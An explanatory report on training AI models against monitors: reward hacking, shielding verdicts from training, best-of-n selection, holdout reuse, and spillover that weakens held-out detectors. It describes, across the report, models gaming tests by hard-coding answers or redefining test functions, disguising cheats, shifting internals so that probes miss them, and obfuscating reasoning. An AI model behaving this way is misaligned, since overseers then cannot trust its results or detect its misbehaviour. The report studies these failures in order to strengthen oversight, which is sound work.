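# Where optimization pressure goes when a model is shielded from its overseer

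## What it means to shield a model from its overseer

Companies that build AI systems usually have another model, a set of tests or a person check a model's output and decide whether it goes any further. Developers can use these verdicts in training, so that the model gets better at earning approval, or keep them out, in the hope that approval remains a reliable sign of good work. Keeping them out stops the model from learning directly from its judge, but whatever still receives the verdicts may start working towards approval in the model's place.

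Suppose a company's billing program crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe. A coding model writes a patch, and a reviewer model accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, a short program prompts the coding model for another patch and submits it to the reviewer, up to twenty times.

The reviewer is the *overseer*, the person, model or test that judges a model's outputs, actions or character. The accept-or-reject step is a *gate*, a check whose verdict decides whether something goes forward. The company is *shielding* the coding model if it keeps the reviewer's verdicts out of the signal that changes the model. But the short program still receives every verdict, which makes it a *feedback path*, a route by which a verdict reaches something that can change the next submission. This path is crude, since the program only repeats the request. If an engineer improves the program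 so that it records which wordings of the request led to accepted patches and uses those wordings more often, it becomes an *outer loop*, a process that selects or changes models, prompts or agents according to how they scored.

The gate measures the acceptance rate, which is the *proxy score*. The company wanted to measure *true quality*, which here means a billing program that copes with Mrs O'Brien. The two usually rise together, but a patch can raise only the proxy score if it satisfies the reviewer without fixing the bug, for instance by hiding the crash and adding a confident comment. Any process that keeps what scores well will favour such patches once they turn up, whether or not anybody intends it. That tendency is *optimization pressure*, and raising the proxy score in a way that leaves true quality unchanged or lower is *reward hacking*. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026),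 on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a common form of reward hacking in which coding agents found the published fix for a bug, in leftover build files or over the network, and built their patch from it. The patches passed the tests, but that was no evidence that the agents could work out a repair from a bug report.

### Why developers keep verdicts out of training

A model penalised by a monitor (an overseer that watches for misbehaviour) can learn to look acceptable while still misbehaving. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that it could pass without solving, by redefining the function that ran the tests. They subtracted reward whenever a monitor flagged a cheat. One monitor was a much larger language model that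 read the code, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activations.

In most runs, the model learned to cheat anyway. Explanatory text followed the code in 29% of cheats under the language-model judge, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and the share with labeled, printed test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Under the probe, the model first settled on cheats that the probe already missed, and later shifted its internal representations so that the probe stopped detecting them. These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model answering without written reasoning, so the exact rates probably won't transfer. Wong and colleagues suggest that larger models may evade monitoring in more sophisticated ways.

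The developer also loses the monitor as a way to measure misbehaviour. If the monitor stops flagging misbehaviour after training, either the misbehaviour has stopped or the model now hides it, and the developer can't tell which from the monitor's output.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* puts this trade-off into a small model. Sort the models that a training process might produce into aligned ones, weak schemers (misaligned models that the monitor can catch) and strong schemers (misaligned models that it can't). Training that merely eliminates whatever the monitor catches leaves the other two groups with larger shares. Take 60% aligned, 30% weak and 10% strong, purely for illustration. Removing the weak schemers gives about 86% aligned and 14% strong: better odds of a good model, and also better odds of an undetectably bad one. Training may do more than eliminate, of course.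 It may generalise, and multiply the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers by some factor R. The share of strong schemers then falls only if

R > 1 + w/a,

where w and a are the original shares of weak schemers and aligned models. In the illustration R has to exceed 1.5. The bar rises with w, so the more often a monitor catches something across separately trained models, the more cautious a developer should be about training on what it caught. That is a counterintuitive result, and it depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure well. One could train against some monitors and estimate R with others, but that takes monitors with unrelated blind spots, and one reader of the post doubted that enough of them exist.

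### The case for training on them anyway

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-authored the evasion experiments above, defends research into this kind of training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training applies optimization pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and that nobody has established the facts behind the usual convention, which treats this pressure as fine for outputs and bad for written reasoning, and hardly considers it for internals. He adds that training tends to take the easiest route, so a monitor doesn't have to be unbeatable, as long as fooling it is harder than learning the honest solution.

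The researcher Bronson Schoen replied that the argument for shielding depends on having a held-out detector, meaning one never used in training. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the reasoning and then the internals, but training on the internals leaves nothing further to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools and that breaking one probe may leave others working. That seems right, but a safety argument needs to establish that other tools still work, and that remains a research question.

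Some experiments do favour penalties. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, larger penalties for detected hacks cut the hacking rate from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set of programming problems outside the training distribution and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. The method needs some access during training to the true reward, or to whether a hack occurred, which developers tend to lack. Wong and colleagues had no such access in their realistic set-ups. In one of these, where the model padded biographies with invented facts, they suppressed the hacking completely by combining a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier training examples, though a redesigned probe barely helped. A milder proposal is to reward reasoning for being easy to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports gains from this but leaves open how well they survive further training or deliberate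 evasion.

So penalties sometimes work, but it is harder to say what a developer can conclude from a clean result afterwards. Even *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* ("CoT" is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning), which tentatively favours training on more proxies, recommends reserving some of them for evaluation, because a proxy is much less informative once it has been used in training.

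### Where a verdict can still go

Suppose the developer shields the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes three places where a score can act: a model's weights, the selection among its outputs, and persistent text such as prompts. A score can also act on people.

A shielded model's weights can still change, and sometimes the shield fails. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that a technical error exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, and that the same error affected two earlier models. One commenter doubted that this mattered, because the affected tasks were things like office work and operating a computer, where the reward should depend only on whether the model finished the job. The reply was that a grader that sees a stated intention to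 cheat will naturally mark it down. Nobody outside the company can settle that question. The post does estimate that an audit of 100 random grading inputs would probably have caught the error, which suggests that nobody was checking.

A shield can also fail to protect a signal even when it keeps that signal out of training, because training on a different signal may still change how the model appears on the protected one. This effect is called *feedback spillover* in this report. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) showed that training on outputs alone can make the unseen reasoning look safer than it is.

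Selection requires no learning. If a program samples fifty patches from a coding model and submits the one that the reviewer scores highest, the model doesn't change, but a patch that exploits the reviewer's weakness has fifty chances to appear and is more likely to be selected if it does. The damage depends on how often the model produces such patches and how many samples the program draws.

Exploits last longer when they are saved in text. A program that rewrites the coding model's instructions according to the reviewer's verdicts, or a memory file where an agent notes what got accepted, can carry one lucky exploit into every later task. Wahi points out that text has an advantage over weights because anyone can read it, compare versions and roll it back. But it is hard to predict how even a one-line instruction will change the model's behaviour across thousands of inputs.

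Developers also read the results themselves. When a model fails a safety test, they adjust the data or the reward and train again. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), Matt MacDermott prefers this use of a test to training on it, but concedes that developers normally use the scores of earlier ideas to choose the next one. No code connects the test to the model in that case, so someone reviewing the training pipeline would find the shield intact.

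### Gate independence

The property at stake in all of this is *gate independence*: passing the gate is still about as good evidence of true quality as it was before anyone searched for a pass. A natural measure is the ratio

P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad).

Suppose the reviewer accepts 95 of every 100 patches that fix the apostrophe bug and 5 of every 100 that don't. A working patch is then 19 times as likely to be accepted as a broken one, so acceptance is strong evidence that a patch works. Then the outer loop finds a wording that makes the coding model add reassuring comments, and these lead the reviewer to accept 60 of every 100 broken patches. The ratio falls to about 1.6 because the patches have changed, even though the reviewer is the same model with the same instructions.

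Different models share many mistakes, so using a different model as the gate doesn't make it as independent as people often assume. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate across models, and more strongly between models that are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Changing the type of judge may not help much, since in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model. Wong and colleagues saw a version of this under optimization pressure, when a model that had learned to evade one judge also fooled three others that weren't used in its training.

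A reviewer could lose its independence even if it shared none of the coding model's mistakes. The outer loop searches for the reviewer's mistakes, whether or not the coding model would have made them too. Having different blind spots helps on the first submission, but much less by the twentieth if something has been steering the submissions toward approval.

People also mistake a gate's accuracy on ordinary inputs for independence. A benchmark of such inputs measures how often the gate errs, but independence under search depends more on whether something can find the errors and reuse them. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random, so that a monitor was right only 90% or 70% of the time but its errors had no pattern to learn. These monitors matched or beat realistic ones of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing cheating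 and at preserving the model's programming ability. With the 90% monitor, a cheat earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and disguising the cheat could not change that. The realistic monitors had systematic errors, which the model learned during training. In a separate comparison, four language-model judges scored about the same on a fixed benchmark beforehand but held up quite differently once a model was training against them.

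### What to ask of a system

A model may be shielded from its overseer's verdict while the program, prompt or team around it isn't, so the first step in analyzing such a system is to establish who or what receives the verdict.

Shielding also depends on how much each verdict reveals. A bare rejection gives one bit of information. A score also shows whether the last change helped, and a written critique may specify what to fix. The form of the verdict matters in practice. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and weighted it heavily, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers while the model's internals changed to suit the probe. When they instead dropped flagged answers from training, the internals didn't shift, although the model still found cheats that the probe had missed from the start.

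The number of tries also matters, as does what carries over between them. In *resampling*, each try is independent of the earlier ones, while in a *directed search*, earlier verdicts shape the next attempt. Twenty independent patches and twenty that each build on the last rejection look identical in a log that records only the count.

Finally, there must be evidence of the result that doesn't come from the gate. This is usually a *held-out test*, one that nobody used for training or tuning. Wahi advises that a study state what its independent evaluation measures, since every available stand-in for true quality is also imperfect. For the billing program, the test could run the patched code on real surnames that neither the models nor the engineer had seen.

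## Discarding what fails: when a test stays informative

MacDermott argues that a test can keep its value when a developer discards models that fail it and tries again, whereas it would lose its value if the developer trained on it. Retrying until a model passes still selects for whatever passes, but if no attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, a pass after ten failures means as much as a pass on the first try. The arithmetic is sound, but most development processes don't produce independent attempts.

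### MacDermott's example

A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but a random idea from the list works only 10% of the time. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to fool, because some slight change to the weights would turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes.

Suppose the developer runs the test only at the end of training, throws away any model that fails, and trains a new one on another random idea. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of these pass. A passing model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer trains about 5.6 models (1,000/180) for each pass.

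Now suppose the developer instead changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. A misaligned model can avoid the penalty through that slight change of weights, so nearly every model passes and the chance falls back to about 10%. MacDermott presents this figure as probable, because nobody can be sure which path training will take under the penalty, whereas the 50% follows directly from Bayes' rule.

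He also gives an everyday version. Alice wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, so she stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. The first one who can do it probably does speak French. Bob puts the same sentence on a poster, along with the prize and the address where he is waiting, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. Bob uses the same test as Alice, but his candidates could prepare for it.

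### Between discarding and repairing

Real developers rarely behave quite like Alice, since they often adjust a failed model instead of discarding it. The formula below covers the cases in between. It is this report's own extension and doesn't come from MacDermott. Let q be the share of failing models that the developer adjusts until they pass, without changing whether they are aligned, and suppose the developer discards the rest. Then

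P(aligned | pass) = 0.1(0.9 + 0.1q) / [0.1(0.9 + 0.1q) + 0.9(0.1 + 0.9q)].

| Share of failing models adjusted (q) | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Pass rate of aligned models divided by that of misaligned ones | Models trained per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first few adjustments weaken the test the most. Of the 1,000 models, 820 fail, and 810 of those are misaligned. If the developer adjusts a tenth of the failed models, 81 misaligned models and one aligned model join the 180 that passed without adjustment. The last column shows why a developer would still be tempted to adjust them. A large training run is expensive, and adjusting a failed model saves most of the cost of a new one.

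The formula pessimistically assumes that adjustments never fix anything. If some do, then for every q, about 49% of the adjusted misaligned models have to become aligned before adjusting does as well as discarding. So a developer who patches failed models needs some reason to believe that about half of the patches actually align the model, and the test can't show this because all the patched models pass it.

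### When the attempts share a fate

A commenter on MacDermott's post objected that the ideas on the list are probably correlated, since many would work if alignment is easy and almost none would if it is hard. MacDermott agreed that his argument only matters when some ideas work and others don't, but he doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy, so testing would still help.

This concession matters more than it seems to. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does, and the test is unchanged. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. After one failure, a model that passes has only a 10% chance, and after two failures about 1%. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass whether or not the ideas work, so the average chance of alignment over all eventual passes is 10%,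 exactly what training against the test would have given.

*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that each failure should lower the developer's estimate of the base rate. The ideas come from the same research community, often from the same people, so one failure is evidence about the rest.

Retry loops in ordinary software have the same problem. In the billing example, the reviewer accepted 95% of working patches and 5% of broken ones. Suppose half of the company's bugs are easy, with a 30% chance that any given patch works, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. If the coding model gets one try per bug, 78% of the accepted patches work. If it gets up to twenty independent tries, only 59% do. The reviewer is no worse at judging a single patch, and the coding model hasn't learned to fool it. But the extra tries mostly go to the hard bugs, where nearly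 every patch is broken, and 70% of those bugs end up with an accepted patch within twenty tries. A system that records only the accepted patch loses the number of rejections before it, which is some of the best evidence about whether to trust the patch.

The reply advises learning from the failures which ideas are bad, and claims that this always beats plain resampling. Whether it does depends on where the test's mistakes come from. Suppose the developer tries an idea a second time after its first model passes. If the test errs at random on each run, a second pass raises the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%. If the misaligned passes come from particular ideas that reliably produce models the test can't catch, a second pass adds no evidence. Inventing new ideas by varying the ones that passed, which is directed search rather than resampling, could then do harm, because it would produce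 more of whatever the test misses.

The reply also argues that training on a test can be the better choice. Whatever the training method, the odds that a passing model is aligned equal the base odds multiplied by the ratio of aligned to misaligned models' pass rates. Training on the test lowers that ratio but may raise the base odds, for instance if a model's values settle before it can fake the right answers. In MacDermott's example the ratio falls from 9 to 1, so the base rate would have to rise from 10% to more than 50% to compensate. That is possible in principle, but the argument rests on hypothetical training schemes and includes no measurement of how much training on any real test would raise the base rate.

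MacDermott himself raises another worry, that aligned models may be much rarer than 10% and tests much weaker. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. He accepts this. He was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only stop or train against the detector, and discarding the model is a third option even if it doesn't always solve the problem. He adds that several independent detectors could be as informative as one very good one. It would take seven tests this weak to reach even odds that a passing model is aligned, and their errors would have to be unrelated, which is hard to achieve with AI judges.

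Some evidence suggests that a second check of a different kind can help. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reanalyses published results on coding models that other researchers had trained with penalties from deception probes. Adding a check based on frozen representations, which training can't shift, ruled out 52 more runs and left 67, about a quarter of the main group. Most of the extra rejections were justified, because in 42 of the 52 runs the gap that the audit used to measure bad behaviour exceeded its tolerance. The check also rejected ten runs that were within tolerance.

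### Keeping the highest score

MacDermott's developer stops at the first output that passes. Many systems instead use *best-of-n* selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, as with the fifty patches mentioned earlier. This is still resampling in one sense, because no verdict shapes any of the outputs. But a fixed pass mark stays the same however many attempts there are, whereas the winning score in best-of-n keeps rising with n. If the very highest scores belong to exploits, a larger n makes the winner less trustworthy, even though no learning has taken place.

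Researchers usually describe how far best-of-n moves a system from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new system is than the original to produce it, then average over the new system's outputs. The literature long used the formula log n − (n−1)/n for this distance. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound:

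KL ≤ log n − (n−1)/n.

Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 scores higher. Selection can at most return 1 every time, so the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when every output is very unlikely and n isn't too large, which is probably the case for a coding model writing long patches.

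The bound grows slowly, from about 2.0 at twenty draws to 5.9 at a thousand, and this makes best-of-n look gentle. But an average distance says little about one rare output. If an exploit turns up in a fraction p of draws, the chance that it appears at least once among n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each draw has a 1% chance of producing an exploit, the chance that at least one draw does is 18% for twenty draws, 39% for fifty and over 99% for five hundred. If the exploit gets the top score whenever it appears, the system returns one with the same probability.

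Wahi works through an exact example with five possible outputs and two imperfect scoring rules.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A is roughly accurate for the common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. The probability that best-of-n returns a given output is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than that output, raised to the power n, minus the same quantity for the output ranked just below. Under score A, this gives the following averages.

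| Draws (n) | Average score | Average true quality | Chance of returning e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 99% |

Quality peaks at eight draws, when selection mostly replaces the worthless output a with the good output c. With more draws, selection starts to pick d, and later e. Quality then falls towards 0.10 while the score keeps improving, so someone who could see only the score column would have no reason to stop. By about ninety draws, quality is lower than that of a single unselected draw.

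Score B is wrong about the most common output, and average quality falls from the start, from 0.31 to 0.18 with just two draws. So no number of draws is safe in general. A score can also be wrong but harmless. If it overstates the quality of every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and more draws can only help.

Experiments on real models show the same rise and fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect score harder must eventually lower true reward. It proposes hedging, which means tuning how strongly selection follows the score. According to Wahi, this tuning needs an independent measure of reward, and a developer who has one is already well placed.

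A simple way to hedge is to pick a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a greater chance of being picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions in 60 test cases. It helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety constraint violations across all the types of scoring error tested.

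*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports better results from lowering the scores of unusual responses. The method trains a predictor to match the reward model's internal features on typical responses. It treats a poor match as a sign that a response is unusual and subtracts a penalty from that response's score. With this penalty, quality kept improving as n grew. In Wahi's example, the penalty should help with score A, whose mistakes are on rare outputs, but it would not help with score B, whose exploit is the model's most ordinary output.

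### Weights, selection and text compared

One way to rank methods is by how far they can move a system from its starting point. Training can change nearly everything about a model, selection can only choose among what the model already produces, and a prompt seems to change the least. By that measure alone, selection and prompting would be safer places than training to put optimization pressure.

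Wahi gives a small counterexample in which what matters is whether the model shifts toward the scorer's mistake. A model produces three outputs with equal probability. All three are worthless, but the score awards one point to the second. One method can shift the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, a KL distance of 0.28. This shift is away from the flaw, so the method's worst possible overestimate is the starting model's own, 0.33. Another method can shift the probabilities to about 33%, 40% and 27%, a KL distance of only 0.013, yet its overestimate reaches 0.40.

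If the scorer's error on any output always lies within a range of width M, then moving a KL distance d changes the average error by at most M√(d/2). For best-of-n with two draws, this bound is about 0.31M. By twenty draws the bound exceeds M, so it adds no information, because the average error could never change by more than M anyway.

Wahi also runs the five outputs through stand-ins for the other two methods. The stand-in for training can reweight all five outputs freely, with a penalty for distance. Under score A it behaves much like selection, with quality rising to about 0.67 and then dropping to 0.40 by the strongest setting. The stand-in for a prompt can only tilt the probabilities in one fixed direction and by a limited amount, so it can't concentrate all the probability on e, and its quality finishes at 0.60. Under score B, the same stand-in ends with a score of 0.87 and a quality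 of 0.04, because its limits don't keep it from the flaw in that score, which is nearer than the one in score A. These are toy distributions, and Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts act this way, but one example is enough to refute a general ranking.

If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, the first method's worst possible behaviour is at least as bad as the second's. But a search through the larger set of behaviours may never find an exploit that a narrower search finds immediately.

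In practice developers combine the methods, and the effects multiply. Suppose a prompt optimizer happens to find a wording that raises the frequency of an exploit from 0.5% to 5%. With twenty draws per task, the chance that the exploit appears at least once rises from 10% to 64%. The best-of-n bound does not reflect this increase, because it measures distance from the model as currently prompted and excludes changes to the prompt.

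### How a held-out test wears out

The tests above have fixed flaws. A model can also do well on a held-out test set by luck, because the set contains a limited number of examples. This luck is easy to control if the developer chooses all the models before testing any of them. For k models and n test examples, the chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 examples, a developer could test a million models with at most about a 3% chance that any result is off by more than three percentage points.

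The guarantee fails once the choice of what to test depends on earlier answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each example and labelled the examples by coin flips, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. An imaginary analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%.

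Each attribute that passed the check looked slightly predictive in the held-out set partly by luck, and combining 500 of them added up these chance effects. Although checking every step against held-out data seems like good practice, the classifier did no better than chance on fresh data.

The remedy is to limit how much each answer reveals. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out set. For each query, it compares the training result with the held-out result. If they agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly match. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with some noise added and deducts one from a budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of queries it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out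 set, provided that the analyst overfits on relatively few of them. Thresholdout prevented the false discovery in the coin-flip experiment.

Their other method, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no, and its guarantee comes from counting the possible histories of answers. Suppose an analyst may ask a hundred questions, such as whether a model has overfitted, and the answers stop after the second yes. Before the hundredth question, there are 4,951 possible histories, compared with about 6 × 10²⁹ if any sequence of answers were possible. The probability of being misled grows at most in proportion to the number of histories, so it stays manageable when there are few of them.

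By the same counting, the simplest retry loop, which receives only bare rejections until it stops at the first acceptance, can't use its feedback to guide later submissions. The only possible history before its twentieth submission is nineteen rejections, so its submissions might as well have come from a list written in advance. The risk that one of the twenty passes by luck is therefore at most twenty times the risk for one submission. A loop that carries its records from one bug to the next loses this protection, because acceptances and rejections then form a pattern it can use.

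Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied the idea to machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They first showed that an entrant can easily exploit exact scores by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score above 50%, and taking a majority vote among them. After k submissions, the leaderboard overstates the entrant's accuracy by an amount that grows with √(k/n), although the entrant has learned nothing about the task.

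An alternative, the Ladder, releases a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, an entrant can improve at most about a hundred times, however many submissions they make, so they can learn little from the scores. The worst-case error then grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Going from 100 submissions to 1,000 raises that bound by about 14%, whereas the error from the attack on exact scores roughly triples. But the Ladder guarantees accuracy only for the best result so far and gives no estimate for submissions that didn't improve on it.

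*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) adapts this approach to AI agents that reuse a benchmark to judge changes to themselves. The agent learns only whether a change was adopted, and the method divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible histories of decisions.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions under the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed, because the entrants hadn't overfitted much. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts similar evidence from researchers who built new versions of well-used test sets. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

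That explanation has limits. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks that score several criteria at once and report the best result so far under any weighting of them. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set still needs to grow only with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria grows even logarithmically with k, the required size rises to the order of √k, as bad as for unrestricted adaptive questions. Simple attacks also inflated scores on four real language-model benchmarks. A reviewer that grades every patch on a long list of criteria therefore reveals much more about the held-out cases than one that only accepts or rejects it, even if both use the same cases.

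Restricting the answers protects only against luck in the choice of examples. This is why Wahi separates independent inputs from independent evaluators. New surnames would expose a billing patch that handled only the names in the old test cases, but they would not expose a reviewer that accepts broken patches with reassuring comments, because it would accept them on the new cases too.

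## A monitor left out of training that weakens anyway

Feedback spillover can weaken a monitor even if nobody consults it during training, so limiting what a held-out test reveals doesn't protect the test. This is a problem for the common plan of training against one monitor and saving another for the final check.

### Six detectors and one coding task

In July 2026, Aether Research, an AI safety group, tested that plan on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it on short programming problems where the reward depended only on passing a public test, so the model could hack the test by hard-coding the expected answer. In runs where it did not hack, its success rate levelled off at around 60%, so hacking could still raise its reward substantially.

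The researchers then subtracted a penalty for looking suspicious. Leaving aside a small bonus for short answers, the model received

reward = R − λP,

where R is 1 if the code passes the test and 0 otherwise, P is one detector's suspicion score between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. In many runs λ was 1. In others it was 0.5, or rose gradually from 0 to 1. If the model can't solve a problem, an honest attempt earns nothing at best, so even with λ = 1 a hack pays unless the detector is completely certain. If the model can already solve the problem, a hack gains it almost nothing. Most of the pressure to get past the detector therefore comes from the hard problems.

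The six detectors were four language-model judges and two probes. The judges were two versions each of Claude Haiku 3 and the stronger DeepSeek-chat, one given only the model's output and the other also given its written reasoning. Haiku 3 had a ROC-AUC of 0.9 and DeepSeek-chat 0.99. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random hack higher than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One probe was trained on honest and hacked solutions to these same problems, and the other on different material.

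Both probes worked on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed whatever text the trained model wrote. A probe could therefore fail only because the text had changed, whereas in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, probes failed because the trained model had rearranged its internals. In each run, one detector supplied the penalty and the other five had no influence on training.

### Evaded or degraded

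A detector can fail in two ways, and the researchers measured them separately. They call a detector *evaded* if its average suspicion of hacks, μ_hack, has fallen. They call it *degraded* if it has become worse at telling hacks from honest answers, which they measured with a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = (μ_hack − μ_clean) / σ.

Here μ_clean is the average suspicion score of honest answers and σ is the typical spread of scores within each group. So d′ is the number of standard deviations between the average scores of hacks and honest answers.

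The invented figures below, which assume that scores follow a bell curve, show how the two can differ. The last column shows the results after resetting the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags about 2% of honest answers.

| Detector | μ_hack | μ_clean | σ | d′ | Hacks caught at a threshold of 0.5 | Honest answers flagged at 0.5 | Hacks caught after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
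| Before training | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Evaded, not degraded | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 4.0 | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Degraded, not evaded | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 1.25 | 99% | 89% | 23% |

In the second row, everything the model writes now looks more innocent, but hacks still look worse than honest code. The detector is useless at the old threshold, but changing the threshold to 0.2 restores its original performance. In the third row, the detector still catches nearly every hack at the old threshold, but only because it flags almost everything, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

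To reset a threshold, a developer needs some answers from the trained model that they know are honest, and they need some known hacks to check that the reset worked. Aether's researchers had both, because hard-coded answers are easy to identify. A developer looking for subtle deception might have neither, and would then interpret the second row as a large improvement in the model's behaviour.

### What happened to the detectors held out

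Most detectors lost a little accuracy even in control runs with no penalty, probably because the model's answers drifted as it hacked more. The researchers subtracted this drop before comparing the remaining losses.

Training against the stronger judge mostly made the other detectors better at telling hacks from honest code. The model rarely fooled this judge, and it explored hacks in these runs only when the penalty was very low. Training against the weaker judge degraded the probes. What the model learned against one version of that judge also worked fairly well against the other, so a held-out version that could read the reasoning gave little extra protection. Training against a probe degraded all the judges quite strongly, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe, though the error bars are wide.

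That last result makes it hard to choose a held-out monitor by common sense. Two probes seem more alike than a probe and a language model, so one would expect the damage to be limited to probes. The researchers say they couldn't have predicted even the direction of the effect between probes and judges before the experiment.

In one severe case, the training penalty came from the weaker judge that saw both reasoning and output. By the end, its suspicion scores for hacks had fallen to about zero, and it could no longer tell hacks from honest code. The stronger judge that also saw both was not used in training, yet its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its ROC-AUC from 0.996 to 0.810. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that wrongly flags 2% of honest answers would have caught 96% of hacks before training and 23% afterwards.

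The stronger judge still flagged the hacks, but it also began flagging honest answers, because the model's way of writing had changed in both. The probes ended up flagging everything too. A developer who tracked only the share of hacks flagged would have missed the problem.

Across all the runs, changes in average suspicion correlated more strongly between detectors than changes in d′ did. If that holds up, held-out monitors are more often evaded than degraded, and resetting their thresholds should rescue many of them. The researchers are unsure how much weight to give this result, because they had only one starting model, one task and a few dozen runs. Their main averages also cover only runs where the model hacked more than 10% of the time at some point, so they describe what happens to detectors once a model has learned to hack but don't measure how often it learns to. In some cases, the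 detector that supplied the penalty degraded less than the held-out ones, and nobody has explained why.

When the stronger judge's suspicion of hacks fell, the weaker judge's fell at least as much. This suggests that a model that fooled the stronger judge might also fool the weaker one. But the drop was often only from 1.0 to 0.9, so extrapolating to a judge that has been thoroughly fooled is mostly guesswork.

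The experiment establishes that spillover between quite different detectors can happen. I would put little weight on its ranking of particular pairs.

The paper by Wong and colleagues supports the finding about weak judges. In three of their runs, the accuracy of the judge that supplied the penalty fell by 43%, and that of three judges from other developers fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The intervals are wide (19% to 50% for the 34% drop), but none includes zero. All four judges had the same instructions, so some of the shared weakness may come from the prompt, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that stronger judges or better prompts might have prevented the drop. They also found that more capable judges lost less accuracy during training, which fits Aether's results with DeepSeek-chat.

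### When only the output is graded

Spillover can also occur within a single answer. In experiments by Drori and colleagues, only the output earned reward, but the written reasoning could also come to look safer.

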